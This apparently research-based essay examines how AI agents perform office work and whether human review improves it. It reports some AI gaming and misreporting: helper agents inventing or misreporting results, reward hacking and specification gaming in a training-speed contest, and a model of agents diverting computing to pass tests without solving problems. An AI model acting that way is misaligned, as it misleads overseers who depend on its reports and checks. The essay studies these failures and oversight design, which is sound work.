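Office work is harder to learn from than a game, because the results arrive late or never. In the game, an agent can see how many objectives it has completed. An agent that forecasts espresso-machine sales gets no score, and the firm may not discover an error in the forecast until a year later. By then the agent may have repeated the error in forecasts for Spain, Italy and Greece, with no sign in any of them that something was wrong.

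### Work that all looks alike

Some faults become visible only when pieces of work are compared. In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to design web pages and app screens for 160 briefs. Each pair of briefs called for the same type of screen, such as a dashboard or a settings page, for two different kinds of business. A program scored how distinct the two designs in each pair were, from 0 to 1. People had also designed something for every brief.

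| Measure | AI models | Human designers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctness from other models' designs for the same brief | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Distinctness of the two designs for paired briefs | 0.581 | 0.902 |
| Share of the brief's requirements met | 93.4% to 99.2% | 98.0% |

The repetition in the AI designs shows only when someone compares several of them, and a client who reviewed just one would probably have found little to complain about. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed the most from other models', but it also repeated itself the most, scoring 0.472 on paired briefs, where a lower score means more repetition. The models can produce more variety, since the average score was 0.811 when the same model designed two unrelated screens.

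The human designers had some advantages. They could browse published designs for inspiration, and several people bring more variety than one model. The model made each design from scratch with default settings, without access to its earlier ones. Rusia and colleagues work for Kombai, which makes AI design tools, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. But the gap is large, and earlier studies of AI writing and code found similar repetition. In those studies, asking for more creativity or changing the model's settings often had little effect.

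Researchers disagree about why AI models give such a narrow range of answers. The usual explanation is that developers train models to give answers people approve of, which reduces variety. Others think the problem starts earlier, when a model learns to predict the most likely text, because the most likely design is a common one.

An agent's explanations can hide the repetition. *Design Theater* (2026) finds that five AI design tools tend towards similar colours and layouts but present them as choices made for the particular case. A business agent could similarly advise the espresso company to enter every country through a large distributor in the capital, with a well-argued local reason each time. A manager who read only the Portuguese report would have no reason to object. If the company's competitors used the same model, the company and its competitors might all be negotiating with the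 same distributor.

### Do small errors add up?

Many people expect AI to fail at long tasks because small errors accumulate. Suppose a market report takes 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and one error ruins the report, the chance of a good report is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. At 95% per step, the chance falls to about 36%. For a 99% chance of a good report, the agent would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

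This argument assumes that the agent never fixes its errors. If it makes an error with probability $e$ at each step and fixes a share $r$ of its errors, its chance of success over $n$ steps is $(1 - e(1 - r))^n$. The table gives the results for 20 steps.

| Chance of an error at each step | Repairs none | Repairs half | Repairs 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 90% | 96% |
| 5% | 36% | 60% | 82% |

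An agent that makes five times as many errors can therefore do just as well if it repairs four-fifths of them.

Agents do repair many of their errors. In the research test, four rented machines kept crashing until the agent found that a system directory was missing. Later, a new experiment seemed to overturn the agent's main result, but the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported results. The main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. This is encouraging, but with only five cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 55%.

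The MIT study of office tasks also counts against the simple argument, because the success rate fell by only 7.6 percentage points on tasks that take people ten times as long. If any error ruined a task and agents repaired none, a 60% success rate would fall to $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, on tasks with ten times as many steps. Repair may not fully explain the smaller fall, since longer tasks don't always have proportionally more steps and a small error doesn't always ruin the result.

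An agent can repair an error only if it notices it. A crash produces an error message, but no message appears when a market figure wrongly includes home espresso machines. Suppose that at each of 20 steps an agent has a 5% chance of an obvious error and a 1% chance of a silent one. If it repairs every obvious error and no silent ones, its chance of producing a good report is about 82%. Making it better at avoiding crashes wouldn't raise that chance.

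The compounding argument is therefore still a good guide to silent errors. Such errors may partly explain why agents in DeliverBench, where each step uses files from earlier ones, did worse on the final packages than on the steps. Poor judgement can have the same effect, because a research agent that drops its best idea after a small test gets no signal that the idea would have worked.

### Does training on checkable tasks explain the failures?

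One popular explanation is that models are best at tasks that can be scored automatically during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. A program can score a vast number of attempts to fix a piece of code, while an expert might need an hour to score one market report. Developers can therefore give models far more practice at work that a program can check than at work that calls for judgement.

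This matches the research test, where the agents did all the engineering but chose the wrong experiments. Kirgis and colleagues point to a similar contrast in their earlier work, in which an agent built an iPhone app and released it by itself.

If this explanation is right, models will also learn to get high scores in ways nobody intended. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as a known risk of reinforcement learning, called reward hacking. Owen and Bye think the reruns in their test were probably an example. Another example comes from a contest to train a small image-recognition network as quickly as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* ("sota" means "state of the art") reports that Claude Fable 5 was the best at both speed and exploiting loopholes.

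Other results fit the explanation less well. A program could calculate the score on Epoch AI's training task, but the models still fell far short of the human method. *Earthborne Rangers* also has a clear score, but in July the models couldn't use it to improve. Epoch AI thinks this is because AI companies hadn't trained their models on anything similar. That may be right, but it makes the explanation hard to disprove, because a lack of training could account for almost any weakness.

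Some of the failures seem to have other causes. The two main explanations proposed for repetitive designs are people's preferences and the prediction of likely text, and neither involves automatic scoring. Kirgis and colleagues trace the ignored instructions to memory. On a long job, the scaffold has to compress the agent's earlier history to make room, and instructions from the first day can get lost. They suspect that the agent uses its time poorly because it learned from human writing. People can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, so an agent that has learned from them may not try to, even though it can.

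Judgement has also been improving, as METR found with newer models' evaluation designs. If the main obstacle is that judgement is hard to score automatically, progress could speed up once developers find a good way to score it. AI reviewers are one candidate, since they kept rejecting the two research papers that human experts also rejected. But neither paper was good, so Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A fair test would include some good papers. Claude Fable 5 was barely better than chance at choosing between research proposals. A model trained to satisfy a judge like that might learn to write proposals that score well without learning to have better ideas.

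## Does human review make the work better?

Reviewers improve AI work when they can tell what is wrong with it and send it back to be fixed. Those who only accept or reject a finished answer often add little, and can make the results worse if the AI is better at the task than they are. Most of the experiments behind these findings used models that are now outdated, or reviewers with no special expertise.

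### Expert feedback on freelance jobs

The main evidence for review comes from Upwork, the platform that supplied most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents running on three models on 322 past jobs. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 requirements for each job, marked the agent's work against them and added comments. A job counted as complete only if the work met every requirement labelled critical or important. If it fell short, the agent could read the comments and try again. Each round took the freelancer about 20 minutes on average, according to VentureBeat.

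| Model | Jobs completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

A gain of 11 to 14 percentage points for 20 minutes' work is good, but some published figures make it sound much larger. VentureBeat's "up to 70%" matches GPT-5's rise from 19.6% to 33.5%, which is a gain of 13.9 percentage points, or about 71% relative to the starting rate. The most striking result, Claude Sonnet 4's improvement from 64% to 93% in data science, comes from 14 jobs. It completed nine alone and 13 after feedback. On the same 14 jobs, feedback turned one of GPT-5's failures into a success and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

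Upwork also chose simple, well-defined projects, 90% of them priced between $10 and $200, and left out the open-ended work that makes up most of its business. The company earns its money from freelancers, so it has an interest in finding that agents need them.

Two features of the design favour feedback. Agents revised only the jobs they had failed, so revision could not lower the completion rate. The comments also followed the same list of requirements that decided whether a job passed, so the agent learned exactly which ones it had missed. The analyst who reviews the espresso company's Portugal report has no such list and has to notice for herself that the market figure includes home machines.

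### Would "try again" have worked as well?

Some of the rescued jobs might have passed on a second attempt without any comments. ShellBench, the test of everyday tasks in which each agent made three attempts, allows a rough estimate of how many. In 33.4% of its cases, some attempts passed and others failed. In a third of those cases, on average, the first attempt fails and the second passes, which comes to about 11% of all cases. Since 57.1% of attempts failed, a second attempt without comments would rescue about one failure in five.

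That is close to the 18% to 23% in Upwork's study. The models and tasks were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it makes the value of the written comments uncertain. A fairer test would return half of the failed jobs with comments and the other half with only a notice that they had failed.

A reviewer who can reliably sort good work from bad is still worth having, even if her comments never improve it. A client who accepted everything Claude Sonnet 4 delivered on its first attempt would have received unfinished work about 60% of the time. After a review, the client would know which jobs were usable and could hire a freelancer for the rest.

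### Comparisons with newer models

Upwork's study used models from 2025, and good feedback might help today's much stronger models more or less than it helped those. Mollick succeeded with Claude Fable 5.2 by giving it a few remarks, which is encouraging, but nobody ran a comparison.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with one of two newer models, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

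This comparison measures how much a better model adds to a person's work. Measuring what the person adds would require comparing these results with those of Fable 5 working alone. The task is also easy to check, because anyone can time a script, so a person's judgement may matter less here than it would for a market report.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is becoming difficult. METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers 20% slower, and it began a larger experiment that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Comparing AI alone with AI plus a reviewer would avoid this problem, since nobody would have to work without AI.

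### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known evidence against assuming that review helps. It pooled 106 experiments, each of which measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed. In many of them, a person saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one.

The experiments used different scoring scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to an effect size called Hedges' $g$:

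$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{alone}}}{s}$$

The top of the fraction is the difference between the average scores, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores typically vary. $J$ is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

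| People and AI together, compared with | $g$ | On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 6.4 points better |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | 2.3 points worse |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | 0.46 | 4.6 points better |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | 5.4 points worse |

People did better with AI than without it, which is probably why working together feels like an improvement. But on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

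Results vary widely around these averages. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the experiments predate today's language models and many used simple systems that sort cases into categories. They also note that the experiments' $I^2$ is 97.7%, which means nearly all the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor prediction for any one firm.

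The results also depended on the type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when people and AI made decisions together, and significantly better results when they created something, such as a piece of writing. But few of the experiments involved creating anything, which is the kind of work most firms would now use an agent for.

### How a good reviewer can do harm

A reviewer with the last word can fix the AI's errors, but she can also replace its right answers with wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right with probability $a$, the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors, and she spoils a share $f$ of its right answers. The share of right answers after review is

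$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

Review helps only if the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones, which means $(1-a)c > af$. Here $a$ is the share of answers the AI gets right, $c$ is the share of its errors she corrects, and $f$ is the share of its right answers she makes wrong. The table shows how the effect of review changes as the AI improves, for a reviewer who corrects half of all errors and spoils 4% of right answers.

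| Right answers per 1,000 before review | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 24 | 776 |
| 900 | 50 | 36 | 914 |
| 990 | 5 | 40 | 955 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. She greatly improves the weakest AI's work, makes little difference to the next one's, and more than quadruples the number of errors in the best one's. To improve the work of an AI that is right 99% of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

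The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the analyst catches a market figure that is four times too high, her review is worthwhile even if she makes a few chart titles worse. A reviewer can also do less damage by asking questions or returning the work than by overwriting it.

### Do people and AI make different mistakes?

Researchers use the term "complementarity" for cases where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. This requires the person and the AI to make different mistakes, and some way to tell whose answer to use. Two studies from 2026 tested whether these conditions hold with language models.

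*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online, using questions on expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception. The AI answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the people's majority vote was correct on 49.9%. The majority vote was right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would have reached about 78%.

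Xu and colleagues tried several rules that used the AI's answer when the AI was confident and the people's answer when it wasn't. The best rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. The AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should answer.

The second study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found more room for improvement. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people in October on tasks that both people and AI find hard, such as deciding whether a model is lying or whether an agent's plan is dangerous. The majority vote of three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The majority vote was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so picking the correct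 answer whenever the two differed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

Pairing a model with a person also had more potential than pairing it with another model. On questions held back for testing, a perfect choice between a person's answer and a model's would have been right 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 74.9% for a perfect choice between Sonnet's answer and that of Google's Gemini. The difference arose because the two models more often made the same mistakes. This is a reason not to replace every human reviewer with a second model, even one that scores as well as the reviewer.

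But nobody has a perfect way to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with AI. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below those of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Both studies used members of the public paid by the task, and an expert reviewing work in her own field would probably catch more. The studies also had the same lead researcher, Rishub Jain, and used similar methods, so they aren't fully independent.

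### Accepting the AI's wrong answers

The people in those comparisons worked without help from the AI. In practice, a reviewer sees the AI's work before she makes up her mind, and may accept it even when it is wrong, a tendency called overreliance.

Shi and colleagues also had people answer the questions with AI assistance. In one version, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason, in random order and with no indication of confidence.

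| | People without help | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right when Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Right when Sonnet alone was right | About 76% | About 84% |
| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. With the suggestions, they did worse than Sonnet alone, which scored 65.3%. Seeing several options didn't keep them from following its errors. In the test of whether a model was lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time.

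In the other version, Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was sure of. People then corrected 21.8% of Gemini's errors, down from 36.2%. They answered 64.5% of questions correctly, about one percentage point better than Gemini alone. They also recognised 89.7% of the dangerous agent plans without help, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's.

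Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the changes. On two of the eight question sets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting people, so some of their advice may have been worse than their own answers.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People used the suggestions as a shortcut, particularly on tedious tasks, and tended to settle on the first one.

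#### Experts do it too

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

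Office workers may behave similarly. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 people who described 936 uses of generative AI at work. The more confidence respondents had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. That may be sensible if the AI is reliable, but it becomes dangerous when a model is right often enough to be trusted and still occasionally makes serious mistakes, because reviewers have stopped looking for them.

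### Correcting a draft and approving an answer

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers had different jobs. Upwork's freelancers pointed out what was missing and left the agent to fix it. A reviewer can see that a spreadsheet lacks a column, or that a translation ignores the client's word limit, even if they couldn't do the whole job faster or better than the agent. The people in Shi's and Xu's studies had to produce the right answer themselves, so distrusting the AI's answer helped little if they didn't know the right one.

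The difference between creating and deciding in Vaccaro's experiments fits this explanation. A reviewer can improve a draft in many small ways, and a comment on its weakest page doesn't harm the others. But a reviewer can change a yes-or-no answer only by reversing it, which either corrects a mistake or introduces one.

The reviewers' knowledge also differed. Upwork hired freelancers with top ratings in the relevant field and gave them a list of requirements. Shi and colleagues paid people from an online pool about $15 to spend an hour on unfamiliar questions. Most firms' reviewers are somewhere in between. They know their trade, but they have no list of what the AI might have got wrong, and they often have little time.

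A reviewer can improve the work only if they are better than the AI at spotting its errors, which is a different skill from doing the task. Mollick could see what was wrong with the Auden website, but he could hardly have built it as quickly. People still have this advantage in much professional work. In July 2026, human graders rejected about 84% of Claude Fable 5's freelance projects, even after an AI critic had reviewed them. However, the graders had a professional's version for comparison, which most reviewers don't have.

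The same person can therefore review one part of a report well and another part badly. The espresso company's analyst should question the market figure, because she knows the trade. She should probably leave the spreadsheet's arithmetic alone unless a program reports a fault, since an agent that has tested its formulas is less likely to be wrong than she is. If she has only an hour, she should check the number of cafés in Portugal rather than the sums.

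### Evidence without a verdict

One way to reduce overreliance is to give reviewers the AI's evidence without its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. People judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker did the same by searching the web, quoting what it found, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict.

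The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of people working without it was right on 80.6%. But this time the AI's confidence helped show where it was likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues measured that confidence by running the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where it was least consistent, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time.

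Sending only those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The people were less accurate than the AI on average, but they improved the results because they reviewed only the roughly one in seven sentences where the AI was weakest. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off partly because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

They then tried nine ways of helping reviewers with the difficult sentences. Reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence were right up to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted reviewers when it was wrong. Only showing search results and quoted evidence, without reasoning or a verdict, helped reviewers when the AI was right without harming their accuracy when it was wrong.

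| What reviewers saw | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |

When reviewers had this kind of help on the difficult sentences, 8.7% of all judgements were wrong, compared with 12.3% for the AI alone. Showing reviewers two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed them, perhaps because they ignored both.

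The espresso company could copy this. Before sending the analyst a finished forecast, the agent could show her the heading and first rows of the table behind each important figure and ask which machines the table counts. She would then judge the source before a fluent report gave her a reason to trust it.

A related method is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar designs reduced overreliance on the AI. But people liked the most effective designs least, so busy staff might well find ways around them.

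### Reviewers change with practice

Help that works for beginners can stop working as they improve. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of reviewers again later, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The AI's evidence no longer improved their judgements of the difficult sentences, and showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse than having no help. A review process that a firm tests only once, with new staff, may therefore be the wrong one a year later, even if the AI hasn't changed.

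Relying on AI might also make reviewers worse. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2025 study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The evidence that they lost skill is weak, though, because the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, and some other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly.

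A firm can measure its own reviewers more directly. It could mix 20 reports with known errors and 80 sound ones into an analyst's normal work over a year, without telling her which are which. Her corrections to the flawed reports would give a rough value for $c$, and her changes to the sound ones would give a rough value for $f$.

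## When does it pay to leave AI work unchecked?

It pays to leave AI work unchecked when reviewing it would cost more than the mistakes a reviewer would catch. That depends on how often the AI fails, how much a failure costs, how long a review takes and how many failures the reviewer notices. A better model mainly reduces how often the AI fails.

### Is it worth trying the AI at all?

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time AI could save on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. In their simplest case, an expert has the AI do a task once, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if it isn't good enough. If the job takes $H$ minutes by hand, the review takes $R$ minutes and the AI succeeds with probability $w$, the expected time is

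$$R + (1-w)H$$

This ignores the AI's own cost, which was about 76 cents per task for GPT-5, compared with $86 for an expert's review and $361 for doing the task by hand. Trying the AI saves time when $R + (1-w)H < H$, or $w > R/H$.

Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a GDPval task by hand and 109 minutes to review the AI's work, so the AI has to succeed at least 27% of the time to avoid slowing them down. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons and would have slowed the expert down, while GPT-5 won 39.0% and would have made the expert about 1.12 times as fast.

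With round figures of 400 minutes for the job and 100 for the review, the AI must succeed more than 25% of the time to save time. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026. At that success rate, the expected time is 437 minutes, longer than doing the job without AI. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, which would reduce the expected time to 335 minutes. The freelance projects in the index usually take longer than 400 minutes, so this only illustrates how a higher success rate can turn a loss of time into a saving.

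The estimate for GPT-5 is probably too low, because it assumes that the expert redoes everything that doesn't beat a human's work. Experts rated only about 29% of the GPT-5 work that lost to a human's as bad or catastrophic. An employer who was content with acceptable work might therefore have used the AI's version roughly 80% of the time, and the expected time would fall to a little over three hours.

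An AI that fails a task once is often bad at that task, so a second attempt is less likely to be worthwhile than the first. If attempts were independent, both would be worthwhile under the same condition. In eight tries, GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of APEX-Agents tasks at least once. Independent tries at its single-attempt pass rate would have produced at least one pass on about 88%. An expert who has rejected one or two attempts should usually do the job herself, unless she can see how to improve the request.

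### Is it worth reading the result?

In that calculation, the expert always reviews the work and notices every failure. To find out when she can skip the review, suppose each unnoticed failure does as much harm as losing $L$ minutes of her time, and that she catches a share $d$ of failures and redoes those jobs.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do the job by hand | $H$ |
| Use AI and review the result | $R + (1-w)[dH + (1-d)L]$ |
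| Use AI without a review | $(1-w)L$ |

Review is cheaper than no review when

$$R < (1-w)\,d\,(L-H)$$

The review catches a failure with probability $(1-w)d$. Each catch avoids the loss $L$, but redoing the job takes $H$ minutes of work. The table shows how large $L$ must be for review to be worthwhile when $H = 400$ and $R = 100$.

| AI's success rate | Reviewer catches every failure | Reviewer catches half |
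|---|---|---|
| 80% | 900 minutes | 1,400 minutes |
| 95% | 2,400 minutes | 4,400 minutes |
| 99% | 10,400 minutes | 20,400 minutes |

At the wages in GDPval, 2,400 minutes is worth about $2,100 and 4,400 minutes about $3,900. A firm whose AI is right 95% of the time would therefore save money by leaving the work unchecked if a typical mistake costs a few hundred dollars, and by checking it if a mistake costs tens of thousands.

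The espresso company's Portugal report belongs in the second group. If a bad forecast leads to a warehouse lease that wastes the equivalent of 30,000 minutes, a reviewer who catches half of the failures saves an average of 740 minutes for every 100 she spends. Review would remain worthwhile until the AI got about 99.3% of such reports right. By contrast, if an error in a weekly summary of coffee news wastes less time than redoing the summary would take, review is never worthwhile, however unreliable the AI is. If the AI is unreliable enough, though, the firm should stop producing the summary.

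A short check can be worthwhile when a full review isn't. Suppose the analyst spends ten minutes confirming which machines the market figure counts, and this catches 30% of the bad reports. At a 95% success rate, her check is worth doing if a failure wastes more than about 1,070 minutes, compared with 4,400 for the 100-minute review that catches half.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but an agent that confuses home and café machines in one country's report will probably do so in every country's. The losses would then come at once, which a small company may not survive, but reading one report could be enough to prevent them all. For both reasons, it makes sense to review more than the formula implies, at least when an agent starts a new kind of work.

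It also assumes that the reviewer never rejects good work. If she needlessly redoes 4% of the good reports, that adds an average of 15 minutes to each review. At a 95% success rate, a failure would then have to waste about 2,700 minutes instead of 2,400 for review to be worthwhile, even if she caught every failure.

A bigger difficulty is that firms rarely know the AI's success rate. If an AI that seems to be right 95% of the time is really right 90% of the time, perfect review becomes worthwhile at 1,400 minutes. A firm can measure the rate only by having someone check some of the work, so the first few hundred reviews are useful for estimating it as well as for catching mistakes.

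The cost of a failure is also an average, so a few disasters can account for most of it. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes, which made up a little under 2% of GPT-5's work. If each cost $100,000, they would add about $1,800 to the average cost of a task that an expert could do for $361.

Finally, the table of choices assumes that work done by hand never fails. In that case, if AI succeeds 95% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its failures, doing the job by hand takes the least time on average once a failure wastes more than 11,600 minutes. But if the expert also fails 5% of the time, reviewed AI work takes less time on average, however many minutes a failure wastes. Whether people should do dangerous work themselves therefore depends partly on how often they fail, which firms seldom measure.

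### When the reviewer doesn't bear the loss

Often one person decides whether to read a report and someone else bears the consequences of its mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, use AI and check the result, or use AI unchecked. The worker weighs her own effort against what she would lose from a failure, but her employer may lose far more. She can therefore check less than her employer wants without being lazy or overconfident.

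Small changes can also make the analyst switch abruptly from checking every report to checking none. Suppose the trouble she gets into with her boss over a bad report is as bad for her as losing 2,900 minutes, and her 100-minute review catches 80% of failures. Reviewing is worth it to her only if the AI fails more than 5% of the time. When it fails 6% of the time, she reviews every report, and 1.2% of all reports are bad and get past her. If a better model then fails only 4% of the time, she stops reviewing, and 4% of the reports that reach the board are bad.

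The AI improved, but more than three times as many bad reports got through. If the company loses 10,000 minutes to each bad report, it would have wanted her to keep checking. This result is theoretical, and real people don't switch so neatly between checking and not checking, but it gives employers a reason to look again at who is still checking whenever they adopt a better model.

### Will checking become the expensive part?

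Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to spread through the whole economy. They argue that the cost of producing work falls quickly as computing power and data grow, while the cost of verifying it falls slowly or even rises because verification depends on scarce human experts. With GPT-5, reviewing the work on a task already cost over 100 times as much as producing it.

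In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

$$\text{expert's wage} \times \frac{\text{time until the truth comes out}}{\text{expert's experience}}$$

A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, but the espresso company might wait a year to learn whether its forecast was right. An experienced analyst can judge the forecast sooner, but she earns more. Firms automate a task when the AI is cheaper than a worker, and verify the result only when their budget covers the cost of checking it. These two conditions give four kinds of work, shown here with examples from the espresso company.

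| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Adding up a month's invoices | Forecasting five years of sales |
| **Expensive to automate** | Repairing a café's machine | Winning the trust of a new distributor |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. As AI prices fall, more tasks become cheap to automate, and competition pushes firms to use the results unverified. They also expect there to be fewer good reviewers, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, and AI takes over the work they would have practised on. Developers can also use experts' corrections and comments to automate the experts' own jobs.

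Much of this conclusion follows from the model's assumptions. It assumes that the cost of automating any task falls towards zero as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it depends on human experience, which more computing power doesn't increase. Under those assumptions, AI is bound to produce more work than people can check. The paper doesn't estimate either cost from data, and it treats firms' verification budgets as given in its main model.

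The model also counts AI work as productive only if it has been checked. But if an agent writes 100 market reports and 95 are right, those 95 are useful even if no one checked them. The simpler cost model above includes the value of unchecked work, so a growing share of it could mean either that firms are being reckless or that AI has become reliable enough to leave unchecked.

The two differ mostly in who pays for the mistakes. The espresso company would lose its own money on the warehouse, so it has good reason to review the forecast. A consulting firm that sells the same forecast to 50 clients might lose only a few fees if it is wrong. Catalini and colleagues accept this point in an extension of their model, where firms verify more if they are liable for more of the harm. They therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini thinks that limiting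 AI to assisting people is unlikely to work because firms face competitive pressure to deploy it, and he would rather build verification into how they use it.

More verification may not always help, though. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents another theoretical model, in which AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to goals their owners don't share, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Owners can pay for verification to reduce this diversion. But when every firm verifies more, useful AI work increases and pushes up wages, which makes that work less profitable and weakens the agents' reason to do it. Spending more on verification therefore doesn't necessarily leave people better off, although moving some money from AI capacity to verification can. The model's result depends on agents caring partly about their firm's profits.

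The cost of verification can also change. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) predicts that it will fall for work that is hard to verify because nobody has built the tools, but stay high for work that is hard to verify because checking it takes clinical, legal or audit judgement. Several ways of checking work already cost much less than having an expert read all of it.

### Work that a machine can check

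The most extreme example comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with Claude, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an extension of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person over 12 working years to read at ten pages an hour.

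The Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. It expressed "full confidence" in the proof in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Under the cost model, this review is nearly always worth doing because it now takes very little effort and catches almost every failure, and nobody has to read the work itself.

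Torres lists four things to check, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's core. Software can do most of this checking, but a person still has to judge whether the statement is the right one, which is a far smaller job than reading the proof. Alpöge had also guided Claude for months, so although the proof is safe to use unread, it was not produced without supervision.

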